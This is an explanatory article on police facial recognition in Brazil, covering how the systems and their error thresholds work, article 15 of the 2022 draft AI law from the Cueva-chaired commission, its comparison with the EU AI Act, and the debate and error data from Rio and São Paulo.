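# Facial recognition and biometric surveillance in the Brazilian AI draft led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva

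## What is remote biometric identification, and why did Brazil need a rule for it?

Remote biometric identification means finding out who someone is by comparing their face, or another bodily trait, captured at a distance, with a database of many people. In Brazil the trait is nearly always the face and the user is usually a police force. Cameras in streets, metro stations and stadiums film everyone who passes, and software searches the images for people the police want to arrest. Several states were already running such systems in 2022, when a Senate commission of jurists chaired by the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva drafted a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The draft restricted remote identification in public places but made an exception for public security and criminal prosecution, and Brazilians have argued about the scope of that exception ever since.

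Fingerprints, irises, voices and even gait can also identify people. AlSur's *Reconhecimento facial na América Latina*, a study from a consortium of Latin American digital rights groups, rates the face as less accurate than the fingerprint and the iris. But facial recognition requires no contact, so the police can use it on a crowd without people knowing.

### From the camera to the police officer

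A live street system works in five steps.

1. The software finds the faces in each frame of video. At this point it has established only that a face is there, not whose it is.
2. It turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it. Ramiro and Cruz (2023), in *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance*, give as examples of measurable features the distance between eyes and ears, the size of the cheekbones and the shape of the jaw. Modern systems mostly learn their own measurements from large collections of photographs, and few of these correspond to anything a person could name.
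3. It compares the template with those on a watchlist, a database of wanted people, and computes a similarity score for each pair.
4. If a score passes a threshold that the operator has set, the system raises an alert.
5. An officer compares the camera image with the photograph on file and decides whether to stop the person.

Everyone who walks past the camera goes through the first three steps, whether or not the police are looking for them. Only the last step involves a human, and it sometimes happens only after police have stopped the wrong person. Moreira (2022), in *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, a guide for lawyers from a campaign to ban the technology, describes a 2021 case in Salvador, the capital of Bahia. After an alert in the metro, the system's operators tracked an administrative assistant across 15 stations, and military police stopped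 him at a bus stop. The officers discovered the mistake only when they compared the wanted man's picture with the assistant's identity card.

Fernandes, Branco and colleagues, in *Revelando rostos, ocultando sujeitos*, use the term verification for unlocking a phone with a face, where the software checks whether the face in front of the camera matches one particular stored face. Identification checks whether it matches anyone in a database. A phone makes one comparison, with a face that its owner chose to register, and an error usually means trying again. A street camera may make thousands of comparisons for each passer-by, without that person's agreement, and an error can lead to someone being taken to a police station.

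A verification system can easily be used for identification, because the camera stays the same and only the database behind it changes. Brazilian football clubs now register a fan's face when they sell a ticket, and a camera at the turnstile verifies that the person arriving is the buyer. In a technical note on the clubs, the national data protection authority, the ANPD (2025), pointed out that the same procedure can pick out fugitives if the clubs share their data with the security forces before match day.

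Many people also confuse facial recognition with photographic recognition, in which the police show a victim or witness pictures from an album of suspects. This method relies on the person's memory, and Moreira lists false memories, suggestion and badly prepared officers among the reasons it has put innocent people in prison. These wrongful imprisonments make software look like an attractive replacement, but they also show that the justice system adopting it already has trouble with mistaken identity.

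Police can run the same search later, on recorded footage. In 2019 a facial comparison between images from a bus in the Federal District and photographs in a police database pointed to a 23-year-old man as a robber. According to Moreira, he was with his mother at a registry office at the time. A rule limited to live cameras would not cover such a case.

### Why the threshold matters

Two pictures of the same man, one from a document and one from a badly lit platform, may get a lower similarity score than pictures of two different men who look alike. Because the score can't reliably separate true matches from false ones, someone has to choose the threshold. A low threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false matches, alerts that link a passer-by to the wrong person in the database. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the system then misses more wanted people.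 Better software and better images reduce both kinds of error, but for a given system on a given day, the operator can only reduce one kind by increasing the other.

The chance of a false alert also grows with the size of the watchlist. Suppose a comparison between two different people passes the threshold with probability *f*, and the list holds *N* people. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a passer-by who is not on the list sets off at least one alert is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small.

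Suppose a station has 100,000 passengers a day, ten of whom are on a watchlist of 1,000 people. At a loose threshold, *f* is one in a million, so about one innocent passenger in a thousand triggers an alert, or roughly 100 a day. If the system also catches nine of the ten wanted people, officers receive about 109 alerts, of which 9 are right. The operator then tightens the threshold until *f* is one in ten million. False matches fall to about ten a day, but the system now catches only seven of the wanted people, so 7 of about 17 alerts are right and it misses three wanted people instead of one. If the police then expand the watchlist to 10,000 names, false matches rise back to about 100 a day.

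Even at the loose threshold, this imaginary system correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent passengers, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure. But more than nine in ten alerts would still be wrong, because wanted people are rare in a crowd. Anyone assessing an accuracy claim for a street system therefore needs to ask what the percentage is a percentage of.

In Rio de Janeiro in 2019, cameras flagged a woman sitting on a pavement as a fugitive, and police took her to a station, where she stayed until relatives brought her identity document. Moreira quotes a press report that the system had given a chance of more than 70% that she was the fugitive. That figure was probably the similarity score, which measures how alike two templates are, not how likely an alert is to be correct. That likelihood also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd and how long the watchlist is.

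The woman the police thought they had found had been convicted of homicide and was already in prison. The watchlist was therefore out of date, a second fault that no change to the threshold could correct.

The same threshold can also produce more errors for some passers-by than for others. Fernandes and colleagues explain that the models depend heavily on the photographs used to build them, and that recognition works less well for black and brown people than for white people, and less well for women than for men. This disparity is a central objection to police use in Brazil, where most people are black or brown.

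### How the cameras spread

Facial recognition has been used in Brazil since 2011, according to Ramiro and Cruz, but its spread in policing is usually dated from the 2014 football World Cup. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025) is a national survey by CESeC, a public security research centre in Rio, and the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU). Rodrigues (2025), in *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, reported for the public news agency that the survey describes the country as a vast field of digital surveillance after the tournament. The survey dates the expansion from 2014 and holds that a ministerial ordinance consolidated it in 2019.

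The Justice Ministry's Ordinance 793, of 24 October 2019, regulated transfers from the National Public Security Fund to the states and set out which projects the money could pay for, including facial recognition systems. Moreira notes that the government of São Paulo signed contracts for electronic surveillance four days later. Such contracts take longer than that to negotiate, so the plans were presumably older than the ordinance, and federal money probably sped up a movement that had already begun.

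Bahia adopted facial recognition earlier than most states. Its system produced 903 alerts in 2019, and Moreira reports that only 3.6% of them, fewer than 34 people, led to arrest warrants. This is a low yield, but it is not an error rate, because it does not separate false matches from correct ones on which the police failed to act. Campaigners cite it as proof of failure, but the state still spent R$665 million on facial recognition systems in 2021.

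Private suppliers did much to make this happen. According to Moreira, manufacturers often began by donating equipment or signing technical cooperation agreements, and the free trials then grew into contracts worth millions. CESeC/DPU also point to the role of foreign companies. Cities with little money could find the offers hard to refuse. Ramiro and Cruz describe a plan in Recife under which the supplier would pay to install street totems with facial recognition, Wi-Fi and advertising screens, and make its money by renting out the screens. In Salvador, the arguments for the cameras included jobs and tourism as well as reducing crime.

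Ramiro and Cruz see an accountability problem in these arrangements. When someone asks how the system works, the company can invoke trade secrecy and the city can refer the question to the company. This matters particularly for thresholds, because a citizen stopped by the police may find that no one has a duty to tell them how close a match the system required.

### The gap in the data protection law

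Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 (LGPD) classes biometric data as sensitive and gives it extra protection. But article 4 exempts processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security, or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. Congress was to pass a specific law for these purposes. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para segurança pública* (2020) stresses in its preface that the exemption was deliberate.

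Their text was the first serious attempt to fill the gap. The president of the Chamber of Deputies had appointed them in November 2019, under another judge, Néfi Cordeiro, and people soon called the proposal the "criminal LGPD". The deputy Coronel Armando later introduced a rival, Bill 1515/2022. In its *Análise comparativa entre o anteprojeto de LGPD Penal e o PL 1515/2022* (2022), LAPIN, a Brazilian research group on internet policy, treats the two as the main proposals in the debate.

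Neither had become law by the spring of 2026. Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Indicação 55/2026* (2026), a request within the lawyers' institute for a formal opinion on Bill 1515, shows that the bill was still open for amendments in the Chamber on 24 April. What happened to it after that is less clear, but a law this important is unlikely to have passed unnoticed, so the gap was very likely still open in December 2026. Narrower measures have also appeared. Lannes and Furuya, in *Portaria MJSP nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil*, examine whether state and city projects comply with a 2025 Justice Ministry ordinance, though an ordinance is not the statute that the LGPD calls for. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) reports that a separate bill on such cameras was on the Chamber's floor agenda that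 July.

Brazilian law still offers some protection. The Supreme Court recognised data protection as a fundamental right in 2020, and Congress wrote it into the Constitution in 2022. The LGPD's security exemption also covers only data processing done exclusively for security purposes, so courts can apply the law to systems that have other uses. In March 2022, consumer groups and public defenders sued the state company that runs the São Paulo metro over a facial recognition project, and a court ordered it to stop. Ramiro and Cruz report that one reason was the company's failure to show that it would use the system only for public safety.

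The ANPD interpreted article 4 of the LGPD in Technical Note 175/2023, after the Justice Ministry asked it to assess *Estádio Seguro* (Safe Stadium), a project to find people with open warrants among ticket buyers. In the ANPD's view, article 4 still requires security bodies to respect due process, the general principles of data protection and the rights of the people concerned, even where the rest of the LGPD does not apply. Mayer Brown's *Key Takeaways from ANPD's Technical Note 175/2023/CGF* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that the impact assessments must consider how these principles affect each processing activity. One of the principles is necessity, which is hard to reconcile with scanning everyone to find a few people.

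The ANPD may be limited in what it can do about a breach. It says it can issue opinions and recommendations in this field, and it gave the ministry 23 of them. In 2024 it added that the ministry should collect less data, keep it for a limited time, be more open with fans, and have a formal legal act to authorise the sharing of club data with the police.

The ANPD can punish organisations outside policing, but it only advises police forces, even when they scan a whole city. It regards football clubs as fully subject to the LGPD because they deal with fans as consumers. In *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, Queiroz (2026) reported in December 2026 that the state of Paraná faced possible punishment over facial recognition in its schools, after the ANPD had found five irregularities, including obstruction of its inspectors.

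### The commission of jurists

The Senate's president created the commission in February 2022 to help prepare a single substitute for three pending AI bills (5051/2019, 21/2020 and 872/2021), not to close this gap (Senado Federal, 2022). Those bills set out principles and rules for AI in general. But a general AI law would also apply to the software behind police cameras unless it made an exception for them. Because the criminal data law had stalled, Congress could use the AI bill to decide how the police may use facial recognition on crowds.

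Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who specialises in data protection, was its rapporteur, responsible for writing the report and the draft law. The commission first met on 30 March 2022, held four public hearings in April and May and an international seminar in June, and approved its final report on 1 December. The report, including the draft law, fills more than 900 pages of the Senate's official journal.

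## What did the 2022 draft forbid and allow?

Article 15 of the draft law contained the commission's entire rule on remote biometric identification. It let the police identify people continuously in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it, and then only in three kinds of case. Congress had passed no such law. If it had adopted the draft unchanged, police forces would have had a year to switch off their live facial recognition, and could have resumed it only after Congress passed a second law.

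The following year, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the draft as a bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, in which he presented the text as the work of the commission (Pacheco, 2023).

### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15 applied only to public security, so it did not cover a shop or an apartment building that scanned faces for its own purposes. The draft gave the police no general exemption like the one they have under article 4 of the LGPD. Their exceptions were the three cases at the end of article 15.

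The article covers systems that identify people at a distance, continuously, in spaces open to the public. A network of live street cameras clearly fits. A single search with a face from a recorded video, like the one that pointed to the wrong man after the bus robbery in the Federal District, almost certainly does not. A police force that runs a month of recordings against its watchlist every night is a harder case. The draft does not define "continuous", so a court would have had to decide whether the article covered this practice.

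The first condition is a specific federal law. A state law would not be enough, nor would a ministerial ordinance, the kind of instrument behind the federal funding of 2019. Article 15 also requires the federal law to provide for proportionate and strictly necessary measures, due process, judicial control, protection against discrimination, and human review. The official responsible must check the software's result before anyone takes action against a person.

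In the Salvador metro case, the military police stopped the man before comparing the photographs, which this clause was meant to prevent. But an officer who glances at two pictures and agrees with the software would probably satisfy its wording. The draft addresses that danger elsewhere by requiring supervisors of high-risk systems to know how easily people trust machines too much.

The second condition is a judge's authorisation, connected with the criminal prosecution of an individual. The Portuguese term, *persecução penal*, covers the investigation as well as the trial. A judge could not approve a camera network for general use, because the request had to relate to a particular case. This condition is hard to apply to street systems, which look for everyone on a watchlist at once. The text does not make clear whether one order could cover the whole list.

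Even with a law and a judge's order, the police could use the system only in one of three cases:

1. to prosecute crimes with a maximum penalty of more than two years of *reclusão*, the stricter of Brazil's two main forms of imprisonment;
2. to look for victims of crime or missing people;
3. when someone commits a crime *em flagrante*, which in Brazilian procedure includes a suspect whom the police chase or find shortly afterwards.

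The two-year penalty threshold is low. Brazilian law treats offences with penalties of up to two years as minor, so the first case excludes little beyond petty crime and offences that carry only the milder form of imprisonment. Theft, fraud and handling stolen goods all qualified in 2022. The other two cases have no penalty threshold.

The conditions are cumulative, which creates a problem for the second and third cases. A search for a woman with dementia who has wandered from home is not part of a prosecution. A robber running out of a shop will be gone before a judge has read the request, and the draft has no procedure for emergencies. Perhaps the commission expected the federal law to resolve this, but read literally, the draft would seldom have allowed the technology to be used in either case.

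Article 15's conditions also could not bind a future Congress, because a later ordinary statute prevails over an earlier one. Congress could have passed a federal law that dropped the requirement for judicial authorization or added to the list of permitted cases.

### Was it a ban?

The draft sorts AI systems by risk. It forbids systems of excessive risk and allows high-risk systems subject to extra duties. Article 14 forbids systems that use subliminal techniques to make people harm themselves, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, and systems that public authorities use to rank people by a universal social score. Article 15 is under the same heading of excessive risk but is separate from this list.

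Mendes presented the draft to her colleagues on 1 December 2022. According to Senado Federal's *10ª* (2022), the transcript of the commission's tenth meeting, she named these three systems as the only ones of excessive risk. She said real-time biometrics, such as facial recognition, could be used in public security only under a federal law "with numerous requirements". She also classed biometric identification systems as high-risk.

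The rapporteur did not present the rule as a ban, and it was not a permanent one, but its immediate effect would have been the same. The draft was to take effect one year after publication, with no transitional rule for systems already running. From that day, a police force scanning faces in a metro station would have failed to meet article 15's first requirement, a specific federal law allowing the practice.

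Article 15 was in effect a moratorium without an end date. It might have lasted a long time, since Congress had still not passed the security statute that the LGPD promised in 2018. Under the LGPD, the police can go on using their cameras until Congress legislates. Article 15 would have kept the cameras off until supporters of facial recognition found a majority for a law authorising them. The Senate text of 2024 did ban the technology, but with exceptions that, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, cover all its current uses in Brazilian policing.

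The placement of article 15 also leaves the penalties for unauthorised scanning uncertain. For systems of excessive risk, the draft prescribes at least a fine and, for a legal entity, a partial or total suspension of its activities. These penalties may not have applied to unauthorised scanning, because article 15 is under the excessive-risk heading but not in the list. Applied literally, the clause would have suspended the activities of a state government, so the drafters presumably had companies in mind. An order to stop operating the system, which the draft also provides for, would have been more practical.

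Even with a federal law in place, police systems would have carried the duties of high-risk AI. Several of these answer problems that Brazilian cities had already met:

- The public body must hold a consultation and a public hearing before it uses the system.
- It must record who used the system, in which case and for what purpose.
- Its data must be accurate and up to date. The watchlist in Rio de Janeiro that still contained a woman already in prison would have failed this test.
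- It must stop using the system if an impact assessment finds risks that it can neither remove nor substantially reduce.

The draft would also have entitled an affected person to a free explanation on request, normally within fifteen days. The explanation had to include the criteria behind the result, so someone stopped by the police would have had grounds to ask how close a match the system required. Suppliers could still have tried to withhold details, because the draft's rules on explaining how high-risk systems work protected trade secrets.

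One of the draft's safeguards against discrimination may have made discrimination harder to detect. Before using any biometric system, a public authority had to issue a regulation protecting people from discrimination, and it could not process data on race or colour unless a law expressly allowed it. But the draft also required tests for discriminatory bias, and testing whether a system produces more false matches for black passengers than for white ones requires data on passengers' race.

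### What the commission heard

The commission heard more than 50 experts in April and May 2022. It discussed facial recognition most directly on 12 May, in a panel on bias and discrimination. Senado Federal's *4ª* (2022) is the transcript of that day. Danilo Doneda, a data protection scholar on the commission, asked the panel whether the risk of discrimination was a reason to prohibit some uses of AI.

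Jamila Venturini, of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, wanted limits on remote facial recognition in public spaces at least until the companies developing it supplied enough proof that it was safe and did not discriminate. She also cited Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, who had called for a moratorium in 2021. Tarcízio Silva, a researcher on algorithmic racism, asked the commission to consider a ban or what he called a reactive moratorium. He called it reactive because people usually defend a moratorium as a precaution against possible harm, but in his view the harm had already happened and researchers had documented it. Silvio Almeida, a law professor, also wanted a ban or a moratorium on some technologies and mentioned facial recognition. Denise Carvalho, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, stressed that the software is often imprecise for people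 who are not white.

Silva also told the commission's members that its own makeup showed how Brazil excludes black people from decision-making.

The panel on degrees of risk, held on 29 April, had reached a similar view. When Mendes summed up the hearings on 18 May, she reported that its speakers agreed that certain uses needed to be, or could be, banned. Her two examples were facial recognition for public security and machines that decide over life and death. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *6ª* (2022), she also cites the missing data protection law for criminal matters as a reason why policing was especially sensitive.

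This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the speakers came mostly from universities and civil society. A separate panel on 29 April included public security among its topics. The guest list for that panel in Senado Federal's *3ª* (2022) consists of industry and technology associations, the banks' federation, an industrial development agency, a children's rights institute and a researcher from O Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition. It includes no police force or security ministry. Government bodies sent written contributions, so the commission may still have received the police's views in writing.

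Business speakers gave the commission reasons not to restrict every use of biometrics. Crisleine Yamaji, of the banks' federation, explained that banks identify customers remotely to prevent fraud. A technology industry association argued that a system's risk depends on its specific purpose, and compared a driverless vehicle on a farm with one in city traffic. The draft follows this logic, since a bank's system would have been high risk at most, while police use would have required a federal law and a judge's authorization.

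The commission also received an open letter from campaigners and 102 written submissions. Many of the submissions called for prohibitions, according to Mendes. The resulting rule is closest to Venturini's position, except in how the moratorium would end. Hers would end when developers had proved the technology safe, while the commission's would end when Congress passed a law, whether or not the software had improved.

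Cueva's recorded remarks at the closing meetings do not mention facial recognition. On 1 December he said the draft reflected the consensus, "or at least the average", of the opinions the commission had gathered, and he recalled a fear that it might do too little or too much. At the handover five days later, according to Senado Federal's *11ª* (2022), he again hoped it had done neither. Mendes called the report a collective work and said the members had approved the text unanimously. Article 15 is therefore the commission's rule, and these remarks do not show what Cueva himself thought of police cameras.

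### The European model

The Brazilian draft closely resembles the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which the EU adopted in final form in 2024. Article 5 of the proposal prohibited four practices. The first three were subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities, the same three that Mendes named. The fourth was real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public spaces, with exceptions. The Brazilian jurists moved this practice to a separate article and permitted it under certain conditions.

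| | EU proposal (2021) | Brazilian draft (2022) | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling law | National law | Specific federal law | National law |
| Authorisation | Judge or independent authority | Judge | Judge or independent authority |
| Urgent cases | Request during or after use | No procedure | Request within 24 hours |
| Crimes of suspects | 32 listed types, maximum of at least three years | Any crime, maximum above two years of *reclusão* | 16 listed types, maximum of at least four years |
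| Other purposes | Victims, missing children, imminent threats to life, terrorism | Victims, missing people, crimes *em flagrante* | Victims of certain crimes, missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorism |
| Human check | Two people | The official responsible | Two people, unless the law exempts the police |

The Brazilian draft differed most from the two European texts in the crimes it covered. Both European texts combine a penalty threshold with a list of serious offences, such as murder, rape and terrorism. The Brazilian draft had only a threshold, which was lower. It was stricter in emergencies, at least on paper, and had no exception for preventing a terrorist attack.

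The final EU Act also restricts searches of recorded footage. The police may not use such searches in an untargeted way, and in most cases they need an authorisation, which they must request within 48 hours. Under the Brazilian draft, occasional searches of this kind were subject only to the general duties for high-risk systems.

### A wanted man at the station

Suppose a camera in a metro station links a man to an outstanding arrest warrant for theft. Article 15 applies because the camera belongs to a police programme and scans everyone who enters, all day.

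The case fails the first condition because there is no federal law, so the police should not have been running the search. The warrant is still valid, and an officer who happened to check the man's identity card could arrest him. The draft has no rule on arrests that follow from an unlawful alert, so it is uncertain how a court would treat one.

If Congress passed the law with article 15 unchanged, the police would still need a judge's authorisation. The arrest warrant probably wouldn't be enough, even though a judge signed it, because it orders the arrest of one man, while article 15 requires authorisation to use the identification system, which scans every passenger. The police would need a second order, and a judge might well refuse to have so many people scanned to find one thief.

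The crime qualifies because in 2022 the Penal Code punished simple theft with one to four years of *reclusão*, well above the threshold. The EU would not allow the search, because simple theft is on neither of its two lists. It is less clear whether the Brazilian draft would allow it if the man has already been convicted and the warrant is for serving his sentence, because the prosecution is then over and article 15, unlike the EU Act, does not expressly include the execution of sentences. The first case would not cover a warrant for unpaid child support, for which Brazilian courts can also jail people, because it involves no crime.

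As the last step, the responsible official must compare the two faces before anyone approaches the man. If the official confirms the match, the police may stop him. If the match is wrong and the police stop an innocent passenger, the draft entitles him to compensation. For high-risk systems, the operator and the supplier are liable in proportion to their part in the damage, and the passenger does not have to prove that either was at fault.

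## Should the police be allowed to use it at all?

In June 2022, while the commission was still collecting opinions, the Federal Police wrote to Cueva arguing against a ban on facial recognition in policing. Ten days later, a coalition of campaigners emailed the commission to demand one. Article 15 satisfied neither side, because it would have required the police to stop using live systems only until Congress passed a law allowing them, and the campaigners opposed such a law.

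Few Brazilian figures existed at the time, so both sides relied heavily on foreign examples. Police in Rio de Janeiro and the city of São Paulo have since released data that test some of the claims made then.

### Why the campaigners want a ban and not a moratorium

The campaign *Tire meu rosto da sua mira* ("Get my face out of your sights") called for a total ban on digital recognition technologies in an open letter dated 8 March 2022. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of digital rights groups, sent the letter, *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais de reconhecimento*, to the commission on 20 June. Its signatories include Access Now, the consumer institute IDEC, LAPIN and CESeC. CESeC also produces much of the Brazilian data on the subject, so many of the figures critical of the police come from a group that supports a ban.

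The campaigners' main argument is that constant, indiscriminate surveillance violates people's rights even if the software never makes a mistake. A street camera scans everyone who passes, without reason to suspect any particular person, which they see as reversing the presumption of innocence. They also expect this surveillance to keep people away from demonstrations, especially the people whom the police already treat most harshly.

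A moratorium makes sense if better software or a good law could fix the problem, and the campaigners think neither could. Derechos Digitales also signed, although its representative, Jamila Venturini, had asked the commission only for a moratorium.

The campaigners see a danger even in better accuracy. If developers train the software to recognise black or trans people more reliably, the police can track those people more easily. This argument is persuasive if one expects the state to persecute them. But fewer false matches are an improvement for innocent black passengers, so its force depends on how far Brazilians can trust their police.

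The letter makes five demands:

1. Federal, state and city rules should prohibit facial recognition in public security, including its use by private contractors.
2. Governments should stop existing projects and help people whose rights the projects violated to obtain redress.
3. They should publish impact reports with spending, stops, arrests and error rates, and the ANPD should require these reports where necessary.
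4. Companies should refuse to supply the technology for policing, and banks and cooperation agencies should refuse to finance it.
5. Public defenders, prosecutors and the ANPD should work for the ban, if necessary in court.

A footnote to the letter distinguishes public security from criminal prosecution, so it is not quite clear whether the ban would cover a detective who searches a database for a face from recorded footage.

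A second campaign, *Sai da minha cara* ("Get out of my face"), took the idea to states and cities. The news site Brasil de Fato (2022) reported that 50 legislators from 12 states and the Federal District introduced bills on 21 June 2022 to ban facial recognition in public spaces. CESeC, IDEC and other groups wrote a model text for the bills. The São Paulo state version, Bill 385/2022, would bar public authorities from acquiring, possessing, developing or using the technology, or hiring others to do so. States and cities run most of the street cameras, so this was a sensible place to start, but a city's law could not stop the state's military police from scanning the same streets.

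### The case for keeping the cameras

Polícia Federal's *Ofício nº 185/2022/DIREX/PF* (2022) responds to the commission's meeting of 18 May, at which Mendes reported support for banning some uses. The Federal Police call a ban radical and ask for rules, controls and audits instead. They also note that 98 countries used the technology and only three had banned it, though this shows only that the technology is common.

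Opponents of a ban warn that it would weaken the fight against terrorism and the trafficking of people, arms and drugs, hinder searches for missing people, waste money already spent and harm the public interest. The point about missing people has some support. According to the Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, the city's Smart Sampa cameras located 63 missing people between 22 May and 22 November 2025. The authorities returned 23 of them to their families and took the other 40 to police stations to close their cases. Being found may not benefit people who are well and do not want to go home, for whom the city has a procedure.

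The Federal Police point out that the Constitution guarantees security as well as privacy, and that the Supreme Court treats no right as absolute. The campaigners reply that isolated benefits could not justify restricting the privacy of everyone in a public space. The size of the benefits therefore matters a lot, at least to anyone who doesn't already agree with the campaigners that the scanning is wrong in itself.

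The Federal Police also argue that critics rely on outdated accuracy data, and that a trained person, not the machine, makes the final decision and is responsible for mistakes. They say a match must never serve as definitive proof of a crime. But the work they describe is mostly done at a desk, where software returns a ranked list of candidates, a specialist reviews it, and an examiner may then compare two faces in detail, whereas a camera operator has to decide before the person leaves the station.

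Rio's military police proposed a similar safeguard at a state assembly hearing in September 2024. According to Brasil de Fato, they suggested forbidding arrests based only on a facial match. This would help prevent wrongful imprisonment, but not wrongful stops. In April that year, the system mistook Daiane de Souza Melo, who coordinates racial equality policy in the city of Nova Iguaçu, for a wanted woman while she was attending a state conference on racial equality.

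The Justice Ministry also chose regulation in its 2025 ordinance, but São Paulo's city government makes the most enthusiastic case for the cameras. The thousandth fugitive caught through its Smart Sampa programme was a 70-year-old man, on the run since 2019, whom a court had sentenced to 32 years for raping a vulnerable person. A camera recognised him as he entered a public health clinic. ABCD Jornal's *Smart Sampa alcança a marca de 1.000 foragidos da Justiça capturados* reports the city's argument that each such arrest prevents many crimes, and cites a poll in which 89% approved of the programme.

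### How often do the police stop the wrong person?

The imaginary station again has 100,000 passengers, ten of them wanted, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. This time, it catches all ten at the original threshold. The table adds an operator who rejects 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly rejects 10% of the true ones.

| | False alerts | True alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
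| Software alone | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 10 | 7 | 41% |
| Original threshold and operator | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Higher threshold and operator | 1 | 6 | 86% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because a high threshold leaves mainly close look-alikes, the faces that an operator is also most likely to confuse.

The campaigners' letter cites British police systems in which 98% of alerts up to 2018 identified the wrong person. Like the 91% in the first row, this is a share of alerts, not of passers-by.

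*Reconhecimento Facial* (Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a study by four military police officers, analysed 1,312 alerts from Rio's city centre in 2024 that an operator had already checked. In 753 cases the patrol did not find the person, and in 58 a fault left no usable image. The police stopped the other 501 people. They arrested 248 and released eight wanted people because Brazilian law forbids most arrests around elections. Another 106 were the wrong person, and 139 were the right person, but the police could find no active warrant for them.

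False matches were therefore 8.1% of alerts but 21.2% of stops. At the 2024 hearing, Major Agdan Fernandes, a technology director at Rio's command centre, put the false-positive rate at 9% to 10%. Brasil de Fato reported this as a share of stops, but it is much closer to the share of alerts in the officers' study. The comparison is not exact, because the major was describing the whole system over a shorter period. If he did divide by alerts, his figure makes the system look better than it is, because nobody knows how many of the people the patrols never found were false matches.

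Of the 501 people stopped, 245 (49%) were either the wrong person or had no active warrant. Rodrigues, citing the CESeC/DPU survey, reports that more than half of stops prompted by facial recognition came from mistaken identifications. The Rio data come close to that share only if outdated warrants count as mistaken identifications.

Ferreira and colleagues compare these results with ordinary patrols in the same area, which stopped 53,218 people and served 86 warrants. One stop in 618 led to a warrant, against one in two with the cameras, so the officers call facial recognition 309 times more effective. The comparison favours the cameras, since patrols also stop people to look for weapons or drugs. But it is still a problem for the campaigners, because far fewer innocent people would have to deal with the police if alerts replaced stops made on an officer's hunch. So far the alerts seem to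 have added to stops rather than replaced them, since the patrols stopped all 53,218 people in a year when the cameras were running.

São Paulo reports fewer mistakes. Its municipal guard stopped 1,334 people after alerts in the six months to November 2025, and 1,198 of them went to jail. Guards released seven on the spot once they proved their identity. They took another 129 to a police station, where the police released them:

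- 36 because the face did not match;
- 88 because the warrant was no longer valid but still appeared in the national database;
- 5 because of other errors in the records.

About one stop in ten was therefore a mistake of some kind, and about 3% involved the wrong face. Prefeitura de São Paulo says nobody was arrested because of a facial recognition error, which is true only if an arrest means a formal order to jail someone. According to AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026), an 80-year-old pensioner spent hours under arrest in December because the system confused him with a rapist. A month earlier, armed police handcuffed a psychiatric patient at a mental health centre over a warrant that was no longer valid. The city fairly blames the courts for outdated warrants, but its guards still act on them.

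AFP counted 59 mistaken identities in Smart Sampa's first year, which implies 23 in the first six months and 36 in the next six. São Paulo had raised its similarity threshold from 90% to 92%, but its watchlist had also grown from about 80,000 faces to 172,000, and it had many more cameras. The city gives the longer list as one reason for the errors. Rio uses a threshold of 77%, which can't be compared directly with São Paulo's because each supplier calculates similarity on its own scale.

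CESeC has separately documented 24 errors across the country between 2019 and April 2025. The most famous victim was João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer. Police removed him from a football stadium in Aracaju during a final, and the state of Sergipe suspended the system after he complained online. The national list must be missing most errors, because the officers' study counted 106 false matches in central Rio in 2024 alone.

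### Do the systems treat black people worse?

In 2019 researchers found that 90% of 151 people arrested through facial recognition in four states were black. This figure doesn't measure how often the software was wrong. Biased software, the watchlist and the choice of streets to film could all contribute to it. Pablo Nunes, CESeC's coordinator, has pointed out that most people in the national warrants database are black. According to a police procurement document reported by Brasil de Fato, the cameras in Jacarezinho, a Rio favela where a police operation had killed 28 people in 2021, would support the "occupation and pacification" of the area.

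Most of the evidence on the software itself comes from abroad. The CESeC/DPU survey cites research in which some systems made 10 to 100 times more errors with black, Indigenous and Asian people than with white people. The Federal Police are right that the technology has improved since, but Nunes cites studies from 2025 in which the bias persists. Another popular comparison, an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, is less relevant because it comes from a 2018 test of software that guesses a person's sex rather than identifying them.

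Brazilian police data are too incomplete to show whether facial recognition misidentifies some racial groups more than others. Major Fernandes told the Rio hearing that his force has no figures on the race of people it misidentified, because race is self-declared. São Paulo recorded race for only 9 of its 36 face mismatches: four white people, four brown and one black. The city says the gaps come from the judicial database, but its guards met all 36 people in person and could have asked their race.

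### Do the arrests reduce crime?

Facial recognition has led to many arrests. For *Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial*, Tajra (2024) asked state security departments for their figures. Bahia reported 1,547 arrests since 2019, and Sergipe reported eight, excluding wrongful detentions. Correio da Manhã's *Smart Sampa auxiliou em 4 mil prisões em flagrante em São Paulo* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Smart Sampa had led to the capture of 2,915 fugitives and helped guards arrest 4,010 people in the act.

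A ban on facial recognition would probably not have prevented most of those 4,010 arrests, because an operator can see a robbery on an ordinary camera without knowing who the robber is.

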